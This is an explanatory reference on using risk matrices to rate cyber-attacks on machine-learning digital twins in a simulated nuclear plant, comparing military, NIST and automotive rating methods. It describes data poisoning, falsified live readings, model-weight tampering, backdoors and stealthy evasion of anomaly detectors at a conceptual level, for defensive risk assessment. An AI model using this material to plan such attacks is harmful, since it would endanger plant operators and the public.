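# Risk Matrices for Ranking Cyber-Attacks on Machine-Learning Control Systems

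## What a risk matrix is and what can be attacked in a machine-learning control system

A risk matrix is a grid that ranks threats. One axis shows likelihood, which is how probable people judge an event to be, and the other shows impact, which is how much harm they expect it to cause. Each cell has a risk level, usually marked with a color, so a team that has rated a threat on both axes can look up its priority. Safety engineers developed the format for military equipment. Security teams now also use it for cyber-attacks, including attacks on control systems that rely on machine learning, meaning software that learns from past data how a process behaves. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) used a risk matrix to rank attacks on the control system of a simulated nuclear plant.

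Machine-learning control systems are a form of operational technology. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this term for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, such as those used in industrial control, building automation and transportation. In these systems, a wrong number may cause a physical action, such as opening a valve, without a person acting on it first.

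### One reading, from sensor to valve

In a nuclear plant, for example, heat from the reactor boils water in a steam generator, and the steam drives the turbine. A sensor on the pipe measures the flow of water into the steam generator and sends the measurement to a programmable logic controller. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, describes such a controller as a specialized industrial computer that reads sensors and uses the data to operate equipment such as gas valves and electrical breakers. Stuxnet, the cyber-attack on Iran's nuclear program that came to light around 2010, attacked controllers of this kind.

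In a conventional plant, the controller compares the flow with a target and adjusts the valve by a fixed rule. In a machine-learning control system, the controller also passes its readings to a trained model. The model takes in recent data (in Spirito and Lamb's plant, 100 seconds of readings taken every 50 milliseconds) and produces an output, such as a forecast of the flow. Control software compares that forecast with the flow the steam generator needs and decides how far to open the valve. The controller sends the command, the valve moves, and the sensor measures the new flow.

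*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes where else in a plant models are usually found. Some controllers run small pre-trained models. Supervisory systems one level up use models to spot early signs of equipment failure, and site-wide systems use them to predict maintenance needs. Large language models mostly stay on the business network, and CISA advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

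A model's position in the control system affects risk. If the model only advises an operator, the operator can catch a wrong output before it moves a valve. This protection is limited because operators who rely heavily on a model can miss whatever the model misses, a danger CISA lists separately.

### How the model learns

A trained model is essentially a very long formula. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each input counts toward the output. Training is the search for good weights. A program runs stored readings through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference means using the trained model on new readings, normally with the weights fixed.

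Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples the network's architecture, the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the number of passes through the data. An engineer can tune these by hand or use automated machine learning (AutoML), in which a program tries many combinations and keeps the best.

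As equipment wears and operators change their routines, the incoming data can stop resembling the data a model learned from, and the model may become less accurate. Engineers call this drift and usually correct it by retraining, which means running the training process again on newer data. Bitton and colleagues describe production systems that retrain frequently and automatically, but they based that description on platforms at Uber and Google. A power plant may retrain much less often, perhaps only when the reactor is down for maintenance. How long an attack lasts depends partly on how often the model is retrained.

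Many of these models are digital twins, which mirror a physical system. In a control loop, a digital twin detects faults or forecasts readings, such as the flow a moment from now. A fault-detecting twin can learn to reproduce normal readings, and the software reports a malfunction when the real readings differ from the reproduction by more than a set threshold. Digital twins have also been used with real equipment, at least on a small scale. In 2023, Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University unveiled a twin of a five-watt research reactor, the industry's first in near real time according to Power Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear*.

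### Three places to interfere

An attacker can attack this loop through the stored past readings, the live data on its way to the model, or the model file. Each route produces a different kind of error, which lasts for a different length of time.

A training-data attack, also called poisoning, alters the data from which a model learns so that the trained model makes errors. Suppose someone changes the stored flow readings for the steam generator. The running model is unaffected at first because it was trained before the change. After it is retrained on the false readings, it makes bad forecasts even from accurate live data. If it forecasts too little flow, the control software may add water that the steam generator does not need. The error persists until someone finds the bad data, restores clean copies and retrains the model.

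Bitton and colleagues argue that ordinary tools for assessing cyber risk are too coarse for machine-learning systems. These tools describe a computer by its software, file permissions and network connections, and do not distinguish a training file from any other file. But an attacker who changes a training file changes the decisions of a model that may be running on another machine.

A real-time-data attack alters the measurements that a running model or controller receives. A sensor may report the correct water flow, but if a false figure reaches the model, its output can be wrong even though the model is working properly. Harm can begin at once. The false inputs stop affecting the model when the attacker stops sending them or an operator cuts them off, and the model's weights are unchanged. Physical consequences can last longer. A reactor that shuts down because of a false reading stays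 down until operators restart it. If a plant saves its live readings for later training, it may save the false ones too, which turns the real-time-data attack into a training-data attack.

A model attack alters the stored model itself, such as its weights or hyperparameters, while the data remain genuine. Changed weights take effect when the control software next loads the file, and they last until someone restores a clean copy or retraining overwrites them. Spirito and Lamb rate model attacks low partly because retraining tends to overwrite the changes. This is reasonable for weights in a system that retrains often, but less so in a plant that retrains once a year. It may not apply to hyperparameters at all, since a training program that reads its settings from the altered file will carry the alteration into the new model.

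A two-axis grid has no axis for timing. An analyst who thinks a slow, lasting error is worse than a brief one has to account for that in the impact rating, and should record having done so.

### The grid

A small matrix has three levels on each axis and nine cells. The one below shows the risk of theft for a bicycle that a commuter leaves outside a busy station every day with a thin cable lock. Impact here means the owner's financial loss.

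| Likelihood | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium (yellow) | High (red): bicycle theft | High (red) |
| **Medium** | Low (green) | Medium (yellow) | High (red) |
| **Low** | Low (green) | Low (green) | Medium (yellow) |

The commuter rates theft as highly likely and the loss as medium, which puts the risk in a red cell. A better lock might move it down one row, to yellow. Riding a cheap old bicycle would move it one column left, also to yellow. Much of the format's appeal is that people with no training in statistics can see both options and argue about them.

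The word "impact" needs a careful definition for a control system because it could refer to model error (the forecast is off by some number of kilograms of water per second), a physical effect (the steam generator overfills) or a loss (the plant sells no electricity for a week). One of these can be large while another is small. For example, a large forecast error may have no physical effect if a safety system intervenes.

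### Where the format came from

The risk matrix grew out of MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety. *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a 2005 briefing by McAllister and Turner, traces the standard's development through successive editions. The first edition, in 1969, had levels of hazard but no matrix. The second, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), set out four categories of severity, from catastrophic to negligible, and six levels of probability, from frequent to impossible. It suggested giving each a number and combining the numbers to rank hazards, but it still had no matrix. The next edition, in 1984, arranged the two lists as a matrix in an appendix.

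By the 2012 edition, *MIL-STD-882E*, the grid had moved into the body of the standard, and programs that wanted a different one needed formal approval. The standard's top severity category covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. Analysts combine a severity category with a probability level to get a code such as 1A (catastrophic and frequent), and the grid assigns each code one of four risk levels: high, serious, medium or low.

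Whoever designs a risk matrix chooses the risk level for each cell, and those choices are open to argument. For example, a catastrophic mishap at the "improbable" level, generally below one in a million, is rated medium, and so is a negligible mishap that happens all the time.

The 1977 standard used words in place of numbers because engineers can seldom estimate the probability of a hazard numerically early in a design. It let them derive a verbal rating from research and the safety records of similar systems. *MIL-STD-882E* still gives preference to representative data on frequency and uses verbal descriptions when such data don't exist.

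For most cyber-attacks on industrial equipment, there are no data on how often they happen. In *Survey of Cyber Risk Analysis Techniques for Use in the Nuclear Industry*, Eggers and Le Blanc contrast the well-established probabilistic methods for severe accidents in non-digital plant systems with cyber risk analysis, which they call immature and unproven. They attribute this partly to changing threats and to digital equipment that fails in unexpected ways. An engineer can look up how often a type of pump has failed, but there is no comparable record for tampering with a digital twin.

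### Likelihood, probability and feasibility

Using the matrix for attacks instead of accidents changes the meaning of its first axis. A mishap in *MIL-STD-882E* involves unintentional harm, such as harm caused by a worn valve. An attacker chooses when to act, so three ideas that were easy to treat as one for valves must be considered separately.

Probability is a number between 0 and 1 for a stated event over a stated period, such as a 0.2 chance that a thief takes the bicycle within a year. In a risk matrix, likelihood is a looser rating of how readily an attack is expected to happen and succeed. It may be based on a probability, but it is often based on judgment alone. Attack feasibility covers only how easy the attack is to carry out, whether or not anyone will try. The thin cable lock is as easy to cut in a village where nobody steals bicycles as it is outside a city station, so the feasibility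 of theft is the same in both places, but the likelihood is lower in the village.

In the nuclear study, Spirito and Lamb based their likelihood ratings on how complex each attack is and how much inside knowledge it takes, both of which concern feasibility. They also assumed a highly skilled attacker. A "high" rating therefore means that such an attacker would find the attack easy, but it doesn't indicate how often such an attacker will appear.

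### What the levels can and cannot measure

Low, medium and high form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances or ratios, so multiplying "high" by "medium" has no meaning. Dollars lost and failures per year are on ratio scales, which have a true zero and equal units, so multiplying them is meaningful. For example, two failures a year at $3 million each make an expected loss of $6 million a year.

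MIL-STD-882 shows how uneven the steps between levels can be. In the 1993 edition's example figures, "probable" covered chances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, a tenfold range, while "remote" covered 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a thousandfold range. McAllister and Turner wrote that a committee chose these figures and that there were too few levels to go down by one power of ten at a time. They also wrote that one in a million came from the munitions world, where it had seemed "unapproachable."

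The 2000 edition numbered the twenty cells of its grid from 1, the worst, to 20. A frequent catastrophic hazard scored 1 and a probable catastrophic hazard scored 2. These scores only rank the hazards, so the second is not necessarily half as bad as the first. Adding or multiplying the scores as though they were amounts can make a matrix rank the smaller of two risks above the larger.

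## Defining the system, the attacker and the attacks to be ranked

Before rating threats, a team has to decide what system it is assessing, who is attacking it and which attacks to rank. These decisions can move a threat from one cell of the matrix to another without any new evidence about the threat. Spirito and Lamb recorded most of their decisions in their 2023 nuclear study, so it shows how such decisions work, including a few that are inconsistent with each other.

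### The simulated plant and its digital twins

Spirito and Lamb built their test system from five parts: a computer running a reactor simulator, a programmable logic controller, the autonomous control system, a database of training data and a computer for the attacker. They were interested in advanced reactors, which may run with few operators or none, but there was no detailed simulation of such a reactor's digital controls. They therefore used a commercial simulator of a conventional pressurized-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators.

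The logic controller was a real industrial device. It took readings from the simulator and passed them to the autonomous control system, so an attack on live data had to deal with genuine controller traffic. The reactor, pipes and valves existed only in software. Yockey (2023), in *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems*, the thesis behind the study, also describes a second test system that was virtual throughout. (Yockey and Lamb are the same person.)

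Each of the control system's 100-second windows covered 70 plant variables, read every 50 milliseconds, for a total of 140,000 numbers. The training data covered 420 minutes of operation, in which the simulator ran the same one-hour cycle seven times. In each cycle, power stayed at 100 percent for 30 minutes, fell to 70 percent for 15 and returned to 100 percent for 15. This is a narrow range of operating conditions, and twins trained on months of varied operation might respond differently to the same attacks.

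Spirito and Lamb attacked three digital twins: a fault detector, a state classifier and a forecaster. The fault detector monitors the whole plant. Its hand-tuned version is a neural network that compresses the 70 readings into a layer of eight units and then reconstructs them. Eight units can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn how the readings normally move together. The state classifier uses seven variables from one steam generator to classify the plant as steady or changing power. The forecaster predicts the same seven variables, which include the total flow.

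They also designed a fourth twin to choose control actions, and the abstract of the journal version, *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, includes it in the count of twins. They left it out of the tests because they could work out the control actions from the other twins' outputs. As a result, most of what the 2023 study reports about valves and water levels is inferred from wrong model outputs.

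The researchers made two versions of each twin, one tuned by hand and one built with AutoML, to find out whether the development method changes the risk. The hand-tuned forecaster took 15 minutes to train, while the AutoML forecaster took 20 hours on the same type of processor.

Combining three attack classes (training data, real-time data and model) with three twins, each in two versions, gives 18 attacks. An attacker would need fewer than 18 separate break-ins to carry them all out. For example, all the twins learn from the same database, so a single change to the stored feedwater readings can have the effect of several attacks.

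### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the 2023 study is a third party with an insider's access who gets onto the control system's internal network while the reactor is down for an outage. Spirito and Lamb assume this person has physical access to the network, outside computers, a wired connection to the control system and its training database, and a comprehensive understanding of the system's design and hardware. They suggest the attacker could disguise the work as routine retraining to correct drift. For the ratings, they also assume expertise in cybersecurity, nuclear engineering and machine learning.

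Granting the attacker physical access is a large concession. *Our models matter* (Yockey, 2023) describes the plant as "air-gapped", meaning that it has no connection to unsecured networks, so someone has to get into the building before any of the 18 attacks can begin.

Every likelihood rating in the study is therefore conditional on this attacker. For any one attack:

*chance that it happens and succeeds = chance that such an attacker gets in and tries it × chance that it succeeds once tried*

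The study's ratings concern only the last term. Suppose, with invented figures, that such an attacker gets in and tries a given attack during one outage in 1,000, and that the attack then works nine times in ten. The chance of a successful attack is 0.0009 per outage, yet the attack would fall under "high" in a matrix built on the study's assumption. The ranking of two attacks can still be right, but only if the attacker is about equally inclined to try both.

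Assuming such a capable attacker is a good way to test a system against the worst case. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives this reason for the white-box assumption, which it calls very strong. It distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about a model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with gray-box attackers in between. A designer choosing defenses may want a worst-case test, but a plant manager deciding how much to spend this year also needs to know how often the worst case is likely to occur.

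Spirito and Lamb rate model attacks as less likely partly because they require insider knowledge, but the study's threat model assumes that the attacker already has full knowledge, so this requirement wouldn't hinder the attacker. A team should either lower an attack's likelihood rating for the knowledge it requires or assume that the attacker has that knowledge and leave it out of the rating.

The timing also makes the real-time-data attack harder. An outage is a good time to change stored data or a model file, and Spirito and Lamb assume that the logic controller is offline during the training-data attack. But their real-time-data attack falsifies readings while the reactor runs at full power, so an attacker who got in during the outage would have to keep a connection until after the restart or get in a second time. That should make the attack less likely, but the study rates it as highly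 likely.

### How the choice of attacker changes a rating

Work on cars shows how much depends on these assumptions. One method in the automotive security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, rates an attack's feasibility by its attack potential, the sum of points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Fewer points mean an easier attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) used this method to compare two ways of pushing a simulated car out of its lane by falsifying one measurement. One attacker knew the car's dynamics and its software settings, while the other had only recordings of normal traffic on the car's internal network.

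Both attackers moved the car about 1.25 meters off course, more than the 0.9 meters needed to leave the lane. The attack that used design knowledge scored 21 points, which gave it a feasibility rating of "low", while the attack that used only recordings scored 8 and was rated "high". Of the 13-point difference, seven points came from knowledge of the design, three from skill and three from time. An analyst who thought the attack required confidential design data would have rated its feasibility two levels too low.

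The attacker's position matters as much as what the attacker knows. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, rated a single physical attack on a vehicle's electronics under several assumptions about the attacker. The attack scored 27 points ("very low") for the first person to develop it. For people repeating a published method, it scored 11 ("high") if they owned the vehicle, 15 ("medium") if they worked in a repair shop and 21 ("low") if they had no permission to touch it. Breier and Hou recommend that teams declare their attacker profiles when they define the system, before they rate any attacks.

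*BALLAST* (2026) tests a defense for industrial control systems that checks a digital twin against a separate monitor based on physical laws. In 100 trials, the defense cut the success rate of poisoning attacks on the twin from 78.5 percent to 12.1 percent. The threat model covers attackers who come in over the network but excludes an attacker with white-box access to both the stored process data and the control logic. The attacker in Spirito and Lamb's 2023 nuclear study is close to the excluded one, so a plant that installed this defense could not simply use the 12.1 percent figure to lower that study's rating for training-data attacks.

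### Ranking classes or ranking paths

Analysts can use a risk matrix to rank either classes of attack or individual attack paths, and the choice affects the result. A class such as "training-data attack" specifies what the attacker alters but not how the attacker reaches it. An attack path is one complete route from a starting position to the harm.

Yockey's (2023) May slides, *Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning*, ranked attack paths, two of which ended in the same tampering with the training database. Yockey rated getting in by guessing a password as highly likely and getting around the login as unlikely. The two paths had the same impact because they allowed the same changes to the data. By September, the report by Spirito and Lamb had a single entry for training-data attacks, rated medium likelihood.

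A medium rating is too low for a plant with weak passwords and too high for one that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, as Yockey recommends. If the lockout works and no other easy path exists, the likelihood of tampering should fall from high to low, but someone who sees only the class rating can't tell that the problem depended entirely on one login.

The automotive convention deals with this by using the most feasible path. Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE 21434 gives this rule as an example, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes the same procedure. In symbols:

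*feasibility of a threat = the maximum feasibility among its paths*

When the ratings come from attack-potential points, the path with the lowest total has the maximum feasibility, and *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) applies the rule this way. (TARA is short for threat analysis and risk assessment.) The rule uses the maximum because attackers choose their own route, so a difficult path gives no protection while an easy one is open. An attacker has to complete every step of the chosen path, so the path's rating has to cover all of them. Under this convention, Yockey's two paths would give training-data tampering a likelihood of high.

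The rule works only if the paths lead to the same harm. Breier and Hou make this condition precise by saying that one path "dominates" another if it can cause at least as much damage and requires no more of any of the five factors in attack potential. In their example, an attacker could extract a secret key with laboratory measurements or read it through a debugging port that the manufacturer left open. Testing the chip against laboratory measurements makes little sense until someone closes the port. After that, the laboratory path may be the easiest one left, and the team has to rate the threat again.

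Taking the maximum gives ten easy paths the same rating as one, although a defender has to close all ten. It also ignores whether anyone would notice the attack, so a team that keeps only the most feasible path may keep one its detectors already catch and drop a stealthier one. In the experiment by ud din and Ahmed, sending random values in place of the real measurement scored only 1 point, which made it far more feasible than either of the stealthy attacks. The best detector flagged 99.9 percent of the altered readings. For the stealthy attack that needed no design knowledge, no detector flagged more than 2.4 percent, against a false-alarm rate of 1 percent in normal driving.

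For a machine-learning control system, it is safer to list the attack paths under each class, rate them separately and give the class the highest of those ratings. The list is longer, but the team can see which path set the class's rating and what would change it.

### What the three classes leave out

A ranking covers only the attacks on its list, so the list needs checking against a broader one. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is a good choice because it sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. For predictive models, which include the nuclear twins, it lists six capabilities an attacker may have: control of the training data, its labels, the model, live inputs and source code, and the ability to query the model. The table compares the taxonomy's main attacks with the classes in the 2023 study.

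| Attack in the NIST taxonomy | What the attacker does | Place in the 2023 nuclear study |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters training data | Training-data attack |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters | Model attack |
| Evasion | Makes small changes to live inputs so that the model errs | Fits real-time-data attack, but no test |
| Backdoor poisoning | Plants a trigger during training and uses it later | Spans two classes, no test |
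| Model extraction | Learns the model's design or parameters | None |
| Other privacy attacks | Infer facts about the training data | None |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that make the model slow or costly to run | None |
| Supply-chain attack | Alters a model or its code before delivery | None |

Evasion is the most surprising gap. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), most research on attacks against machine learning in industrial control has concerned evasion rather than poisoning. Spirito and Lamb falsified a valve's position so that a healthy plant looked faulty. An evasion attack could make a faulty plant look healthy, which seems more dangerous. It may also be harder, since the false readings must remain physically plausible, although the 2026 paper cites work showing that attackers can fool some detectors while controlling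 only part of the data. Evasion belongs in the real-time-data class as a separate path with its own rating.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave when a particular pattern appears, then supplies that pattern in the live data, so the attack doesn't fit in a single class. Vassilev and colleagues point out that, in the literature they cover, only backdoor attacks need control of both training data and live inputs. A matrix that rates the two kinds of access separately can miss what an attacker could do with both.

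The study can reasonably leave out model extraction because its attacker already knows the design and would gain little by stealing it. For an outsider, extraction could make the other attacks possible. A team that assumes a weaker attacker therefore has to add extraction to its list of attacks as well as lower some of its ratings.

Privacy attacks are missing for a different reason. Spirito and Lamb measured impact by the change in a model's accuracy, and privacy attacks don't make a model less accurate. An attacker might work out from a model's outputs how a plant has been running, or whether a particular incident was in the training data. On Spirito and Lamb's scale, that would have no impact, however much the plant's owner wanted to keep the information secret. To rank privacy attacks, a team would need an impact scale that includes loss of confidential information.

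Supply-chain attacks involve a different kind of attacker, who tampers with a software library or a pre-trained model at a supplier and never has to enter the plant. The air gap doesn't prevent such an attack if staff carry the altered product inside and install it. Yockey's September 2023 talk recommends checking the supply chain for vulnerabilities, but the study doesn't rate this threat.

Earlier work in the same research program used wider lists. In *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations*, Spirito, Zhang and colleagues (2021) listed everything in a fictional control system that someone might attack, including the data, the algorithms, the supplier, its experts and its quarterly updates, before asking what an attacker would need to be able to do. In *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics*, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues (2022) used six attack scenarios,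 including evasion, a backdoor and an insider's inference attack on a model, and also described a supply-chain scenario. The three classes of 2023 are easier to test and to fit on a grid, but they cover only some of the possible attacks.

NIST's taxonomy isn't a complete list for a power plant either, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. A team therefore also needs a list of conventional attacks, such as disabling a server or changing the logic controller's program. Any attack that the team identifies but doesn't rate should stay on the list, labeled "unrated". Otherwise, people who see only the finished matrix may assume that the team judged the attack harmless.

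## Rating likelihood

After listing the attacks, a team has to judge how likely each one is to happen and succeed. Different procedures can rate the same attack very differently. Spirito and Lamb rated a training-data attack on their simulated nuclear plant as medium likelihood, but the point system in the automotive standard can rate the same attack "very low", its lowest level. Both ratings can be right because they measure different things, so a team needs to decide what the likelihood axis should measure before filling in the matrix.

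### Judging complexity and inside knowledge

Spirito and Lamb based their likelihood ratings on complexity and inside knowledge. The ratings are relative, so "high" means an attack is easier than the others in the study, not that it is easy in absolute terms. The hand-tuned and AutoML twins have the same likelihoods, which makes sense because an attacker reaches the data the same way however the engineers tuned the model.

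In the September 2023 talk, Yockey listed reasons for and against each class. The last column below adds the rating from the report Spirito and Lamb published that month.

| Attack class | Reasons for a higher rating | Reasons for a lower rating | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data attack | Simple to devise; many database weaknesses are public | Works only after retraining; well known and often detected | Medium |
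| Real-time-data attack | Many tools exist; easy to hide; not very well known | Many controllers use proprietary network protocols | High |
| Model attack | Most model files sit unencrypted on a local machine | Takes detailed knowledge of the model; may have unintended effects; hard to test beforehand | Low |

The ratings happen to match a simple count of the reasons for and against an attack being likely. Medium has two for and two against, high has three for and one against, and low has one for and three against. Yockey doesn't describe counting them, and counting would be a poor method because some reasons matter more than others. In a plant that never retrains its models, for example, the need for retraining outweighs every other reason in the first row, because the false data never reach a model.

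Some of the reasons given for the likelihood ratings go beyond complexity and inside knowledge. They include detection, which affects whether defenders stop the attack in time, and unintended effects, which may deter an attacker from trying. Both are sensible to consider, but readers can't separate them once they are combined into a single "medium" rating. Being well known also complicates an attack's rating, because it makes the attack easier both to copy and to catch.

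Judgments like these can shift without new evidence. In the May 2023 slides, Yockey rated the likelihood of one way of changing a model's weights as medium and of changing its hyperparameters as low, although the attacker gained access the same way in both cases. By September, both were in a single category, "model attack", which was rated low.

The procedure is still useful because a small team can finish it in an afternoon without incident data, and because the written list of reasons gives other people something specific to dispute. For example, an engineer whose plant uses an open, well-documented network protocol can strike out the only reason listed for considering real-time-data attacks unlikely.

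### Combining the chance of an attempt with the chance of success

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) separates two judgments that the nuclear study combines or omits. An analyst first rates how likely an attacker is to try, then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. Both ratings use five levels, from very low to very high.

For the chance of an attempt, the analyst considers the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Intent covers what the attacker wants and how much the attacker minds being caught. Targeting ranges from people who pick no particular victim to people who persistently study one organization. For the chance of harm, the analyst considers capability again, together with the weaknesses in the system. A table then combines the two ratings into an overall likelihood:

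| Chance of an attempt | Harm very high | Harm high | Harm moderate | Harm low | Harm very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| **High** | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **Moderate** | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| **Low** | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| **Very low** | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

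The columns of the risk matrix show the chance that an attempted attack causes harm, and the rows show the size of that harm.

It is useful to rate the chance that someone attempts an attack separately from the chance that it succeeds, because the two call for different remedies. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* illustrates this with attacks that flood a website with traffic. How often the site goes down depends on how often someone floods it and how often the flood succeeds. A site that is attacked often but withstands nearly every attack might have the same downtime as one that is attacked rarely and fails every time, though only the second would gain much from extra capacity.

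The nuclear study assumes that an attack is attempted, so its medium rating corresponds roughly to a moderate chance that the attempt causes harm. Given that chance, the overall likelihood is high if an attempt is almost certain, moderate if it is somewhat or highly likely, and low if it is unlikely. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on how likely an attempt is, which the study didn't assess.

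An attack can't happen and succeed more often than someone tries it, so the overall likelihood should never exceed the lower of the two ratings, but it does in 14 of the table's 25 cells. For example, the table combines a low chance of an attempt and a high chance of harm into "moderate". If the guide's 0-to-100 bands are read as percentages, the most this pair could give is 20 percent times 95 percent, or 19 percent, which falls in the "low" band.

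NIST states in a footnote that its likelihood is a score and not a probability in the statistical sense. That is a fair defense of the table, but it means an overall "moderate" does not imply that an attack will happen about half the time. The table's ratings are cautious, especially for attacks that are easy but few people would attempt. A nuclear operator may welcome this caution, as long as the people reading the matrix know about it.

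The guide's likelihood scale for attacks also lacks a time period. It uses phrases such as "highly likely", whereas the scale for accidents gives frequencies, such as one to ten events a year for "moderate" and less than one in ten years for "very low". Without a stated period, one analyst may rate the likelihood of an attack over the next year and another over the plant's whole working life. Writing "within the next 12 months" at the top of the column easily fixes this.

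In *Modeling Attacker "Danger" Based on Classification and Cyber-Physical System Security*, Umanskiy, Korol and colleagues score attackers by multiplying weights for capability, chance of success and motivation. Their capability weights include 1 for cyberterrorists, 0.75 for state-backed attackers, 0.5 for criminal groups and 0.001 for vandals. Ranking terrorists above states is hard to reconcile with Stuxnet, which is widely attributed to state-backed attackers. The weights are expert judgments, and writing them as decimals adds no information about how often each kind of attacker will attack a plant.

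### Adding up attack potential

The attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 replaces one broad judgment with five narrower ones, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) describe in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. Elapsed time includes the time needed to find the weakness and to carry out the attack. Expertise is the attacker's skill, and knowledge is what the attacker must know about the particular system. The window of opportunity depends on the type of access and how long the attacker needs it. Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to custom-built devices.

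Breier and Hou reproduce the standard's example points:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
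| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialized: 4; bespoke: 7; several bespoke: 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The highest possible total is 57, so more than half of the range falls in the very low band.

The points are conventions rather than measurements. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list the points used in EVITA, an earlier European project on vehicle security. These match the standard's, except that EVITA gives 10 points to an attack that takes up to six months, while the standard gives 17. An attack that needs four months and scores a total of 8 on the other factors therefore gets 25 points under the standard, which is very low feasibility, but 18 under EVITA, which falls in the range that the standard calls medium.

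The method's main advantage is that it makes disagreements specific. Two analysts who reach different totals can see at once that they disagree about, for example, whether the design documents are public or confidential, and can then check.

In practice, analysts still disagree a good deal. Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues in the car industry, who found that the method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results. Analysts disagreed especially about what "window of opportunity" means. For machine-learning models in automated driving, Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express an attacker's effort.

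Likelihood is also hard to rate because an attack takes less effort once somebody publishes a working method. In Breier and Hou's example, the effort fell by 16 points, more than the width of the medium and low bands combined. Smart card evaluators handle this by rating the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make that distinction.

The standard also offers a much simpler method based only on where the attacker has to be. An attack over a distant network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access to the device low, and one that needs physical contact very low. This method is quick but too crude for the nuclear plant, where the attacker plugs into the internal network. An analyst would rate that attack medium if they called it "adjacent", but very low if they called it "physical" because somebody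 has to walk into the building.

### One attack with two ratings

The scores below for the nuclear training-data attack are this reference's own, since Spirito and Lamb didn't use the attack-potential method. The method's point values come from an industry with very different products.

| Factor | Assumption | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month to prepare and carry out | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
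| Knowledge of the system | Confidential design information | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult: a guarded site with no outside connection | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard computers and software | 0 |
| **Total** | **Very low feasibility** | **27** |

Spirito and Lamb rated the likelihood of the same attack as medium. The ratings differ mainly because they assume different starting points. The 27 points measure the effort for an attacker who starts outside with nothing. The nuclear study assumes the attacker already has access, understands the design and has the necessary skills. Those advantages account for 23 of the 27 points.

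Subtracting 23 points leaves only 4, which would be high feasibility, not medium. The remaining difference comes from factors the point system doesn't count. The false data do nothing until someone retrains the model, and defenders may notice them first. Yockey listed both as reasons for a lower rating. The scales also differ, since the study rated three classes relative to each other, while the points refer to fixed bands.

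A plant manager could accept both ratings, because an outsider would find the whole attack very hard, while someone who had already overcome the barriers would find the rest moderately easy. Problems arise only if a team compares the 27-point rating for one attack with an "already inside" rating for another on the same grid.

Recalculating the total under different assumptions also shows which ones matter most. If the attacker is a maintenance engineer with routine access, the window of opportunity drops from 10 points to 1 and the total becomes 18, which is medium. If the attack requires a proficient person rather than an expert, the total becomes 24, just inside the low band. A team should try such changes before it records a rating, particularly when the total is within a few points of a boundary.

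### Feasibility and frequency

Even a perfect feasibility rating wouldn't predict the number of attacks, which also depends on how often people try. Feasibility mainly affects the chance of success. It affects the number of attempts only indirectly, because fewer people can mount a difficult attack and some of those who could will choose something easier. Motive can matter more than difficulty. By most accounts, Stuxnet took a team of specialists far longer than six months to develop. It happened even though time and expertise alone would give it 19 + 8 = 27 points, or very low feasibility. Many very easy attacks never happen because nobody gains from them.

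A team that wants frequencies therefore needs evidence about real attackers, and there is little of it for machine learning in power plants. Yockey cites a 380 percent rise in cyber-attacks on the EU energy sector between 2014 and 2015, and a rise of over 500 percent in the United States over ten years. Neither figure can be converted into attacks per year without a starting count. Both also cover attacks on energy companies in general, and most of those attacks may not have involved a trained model.

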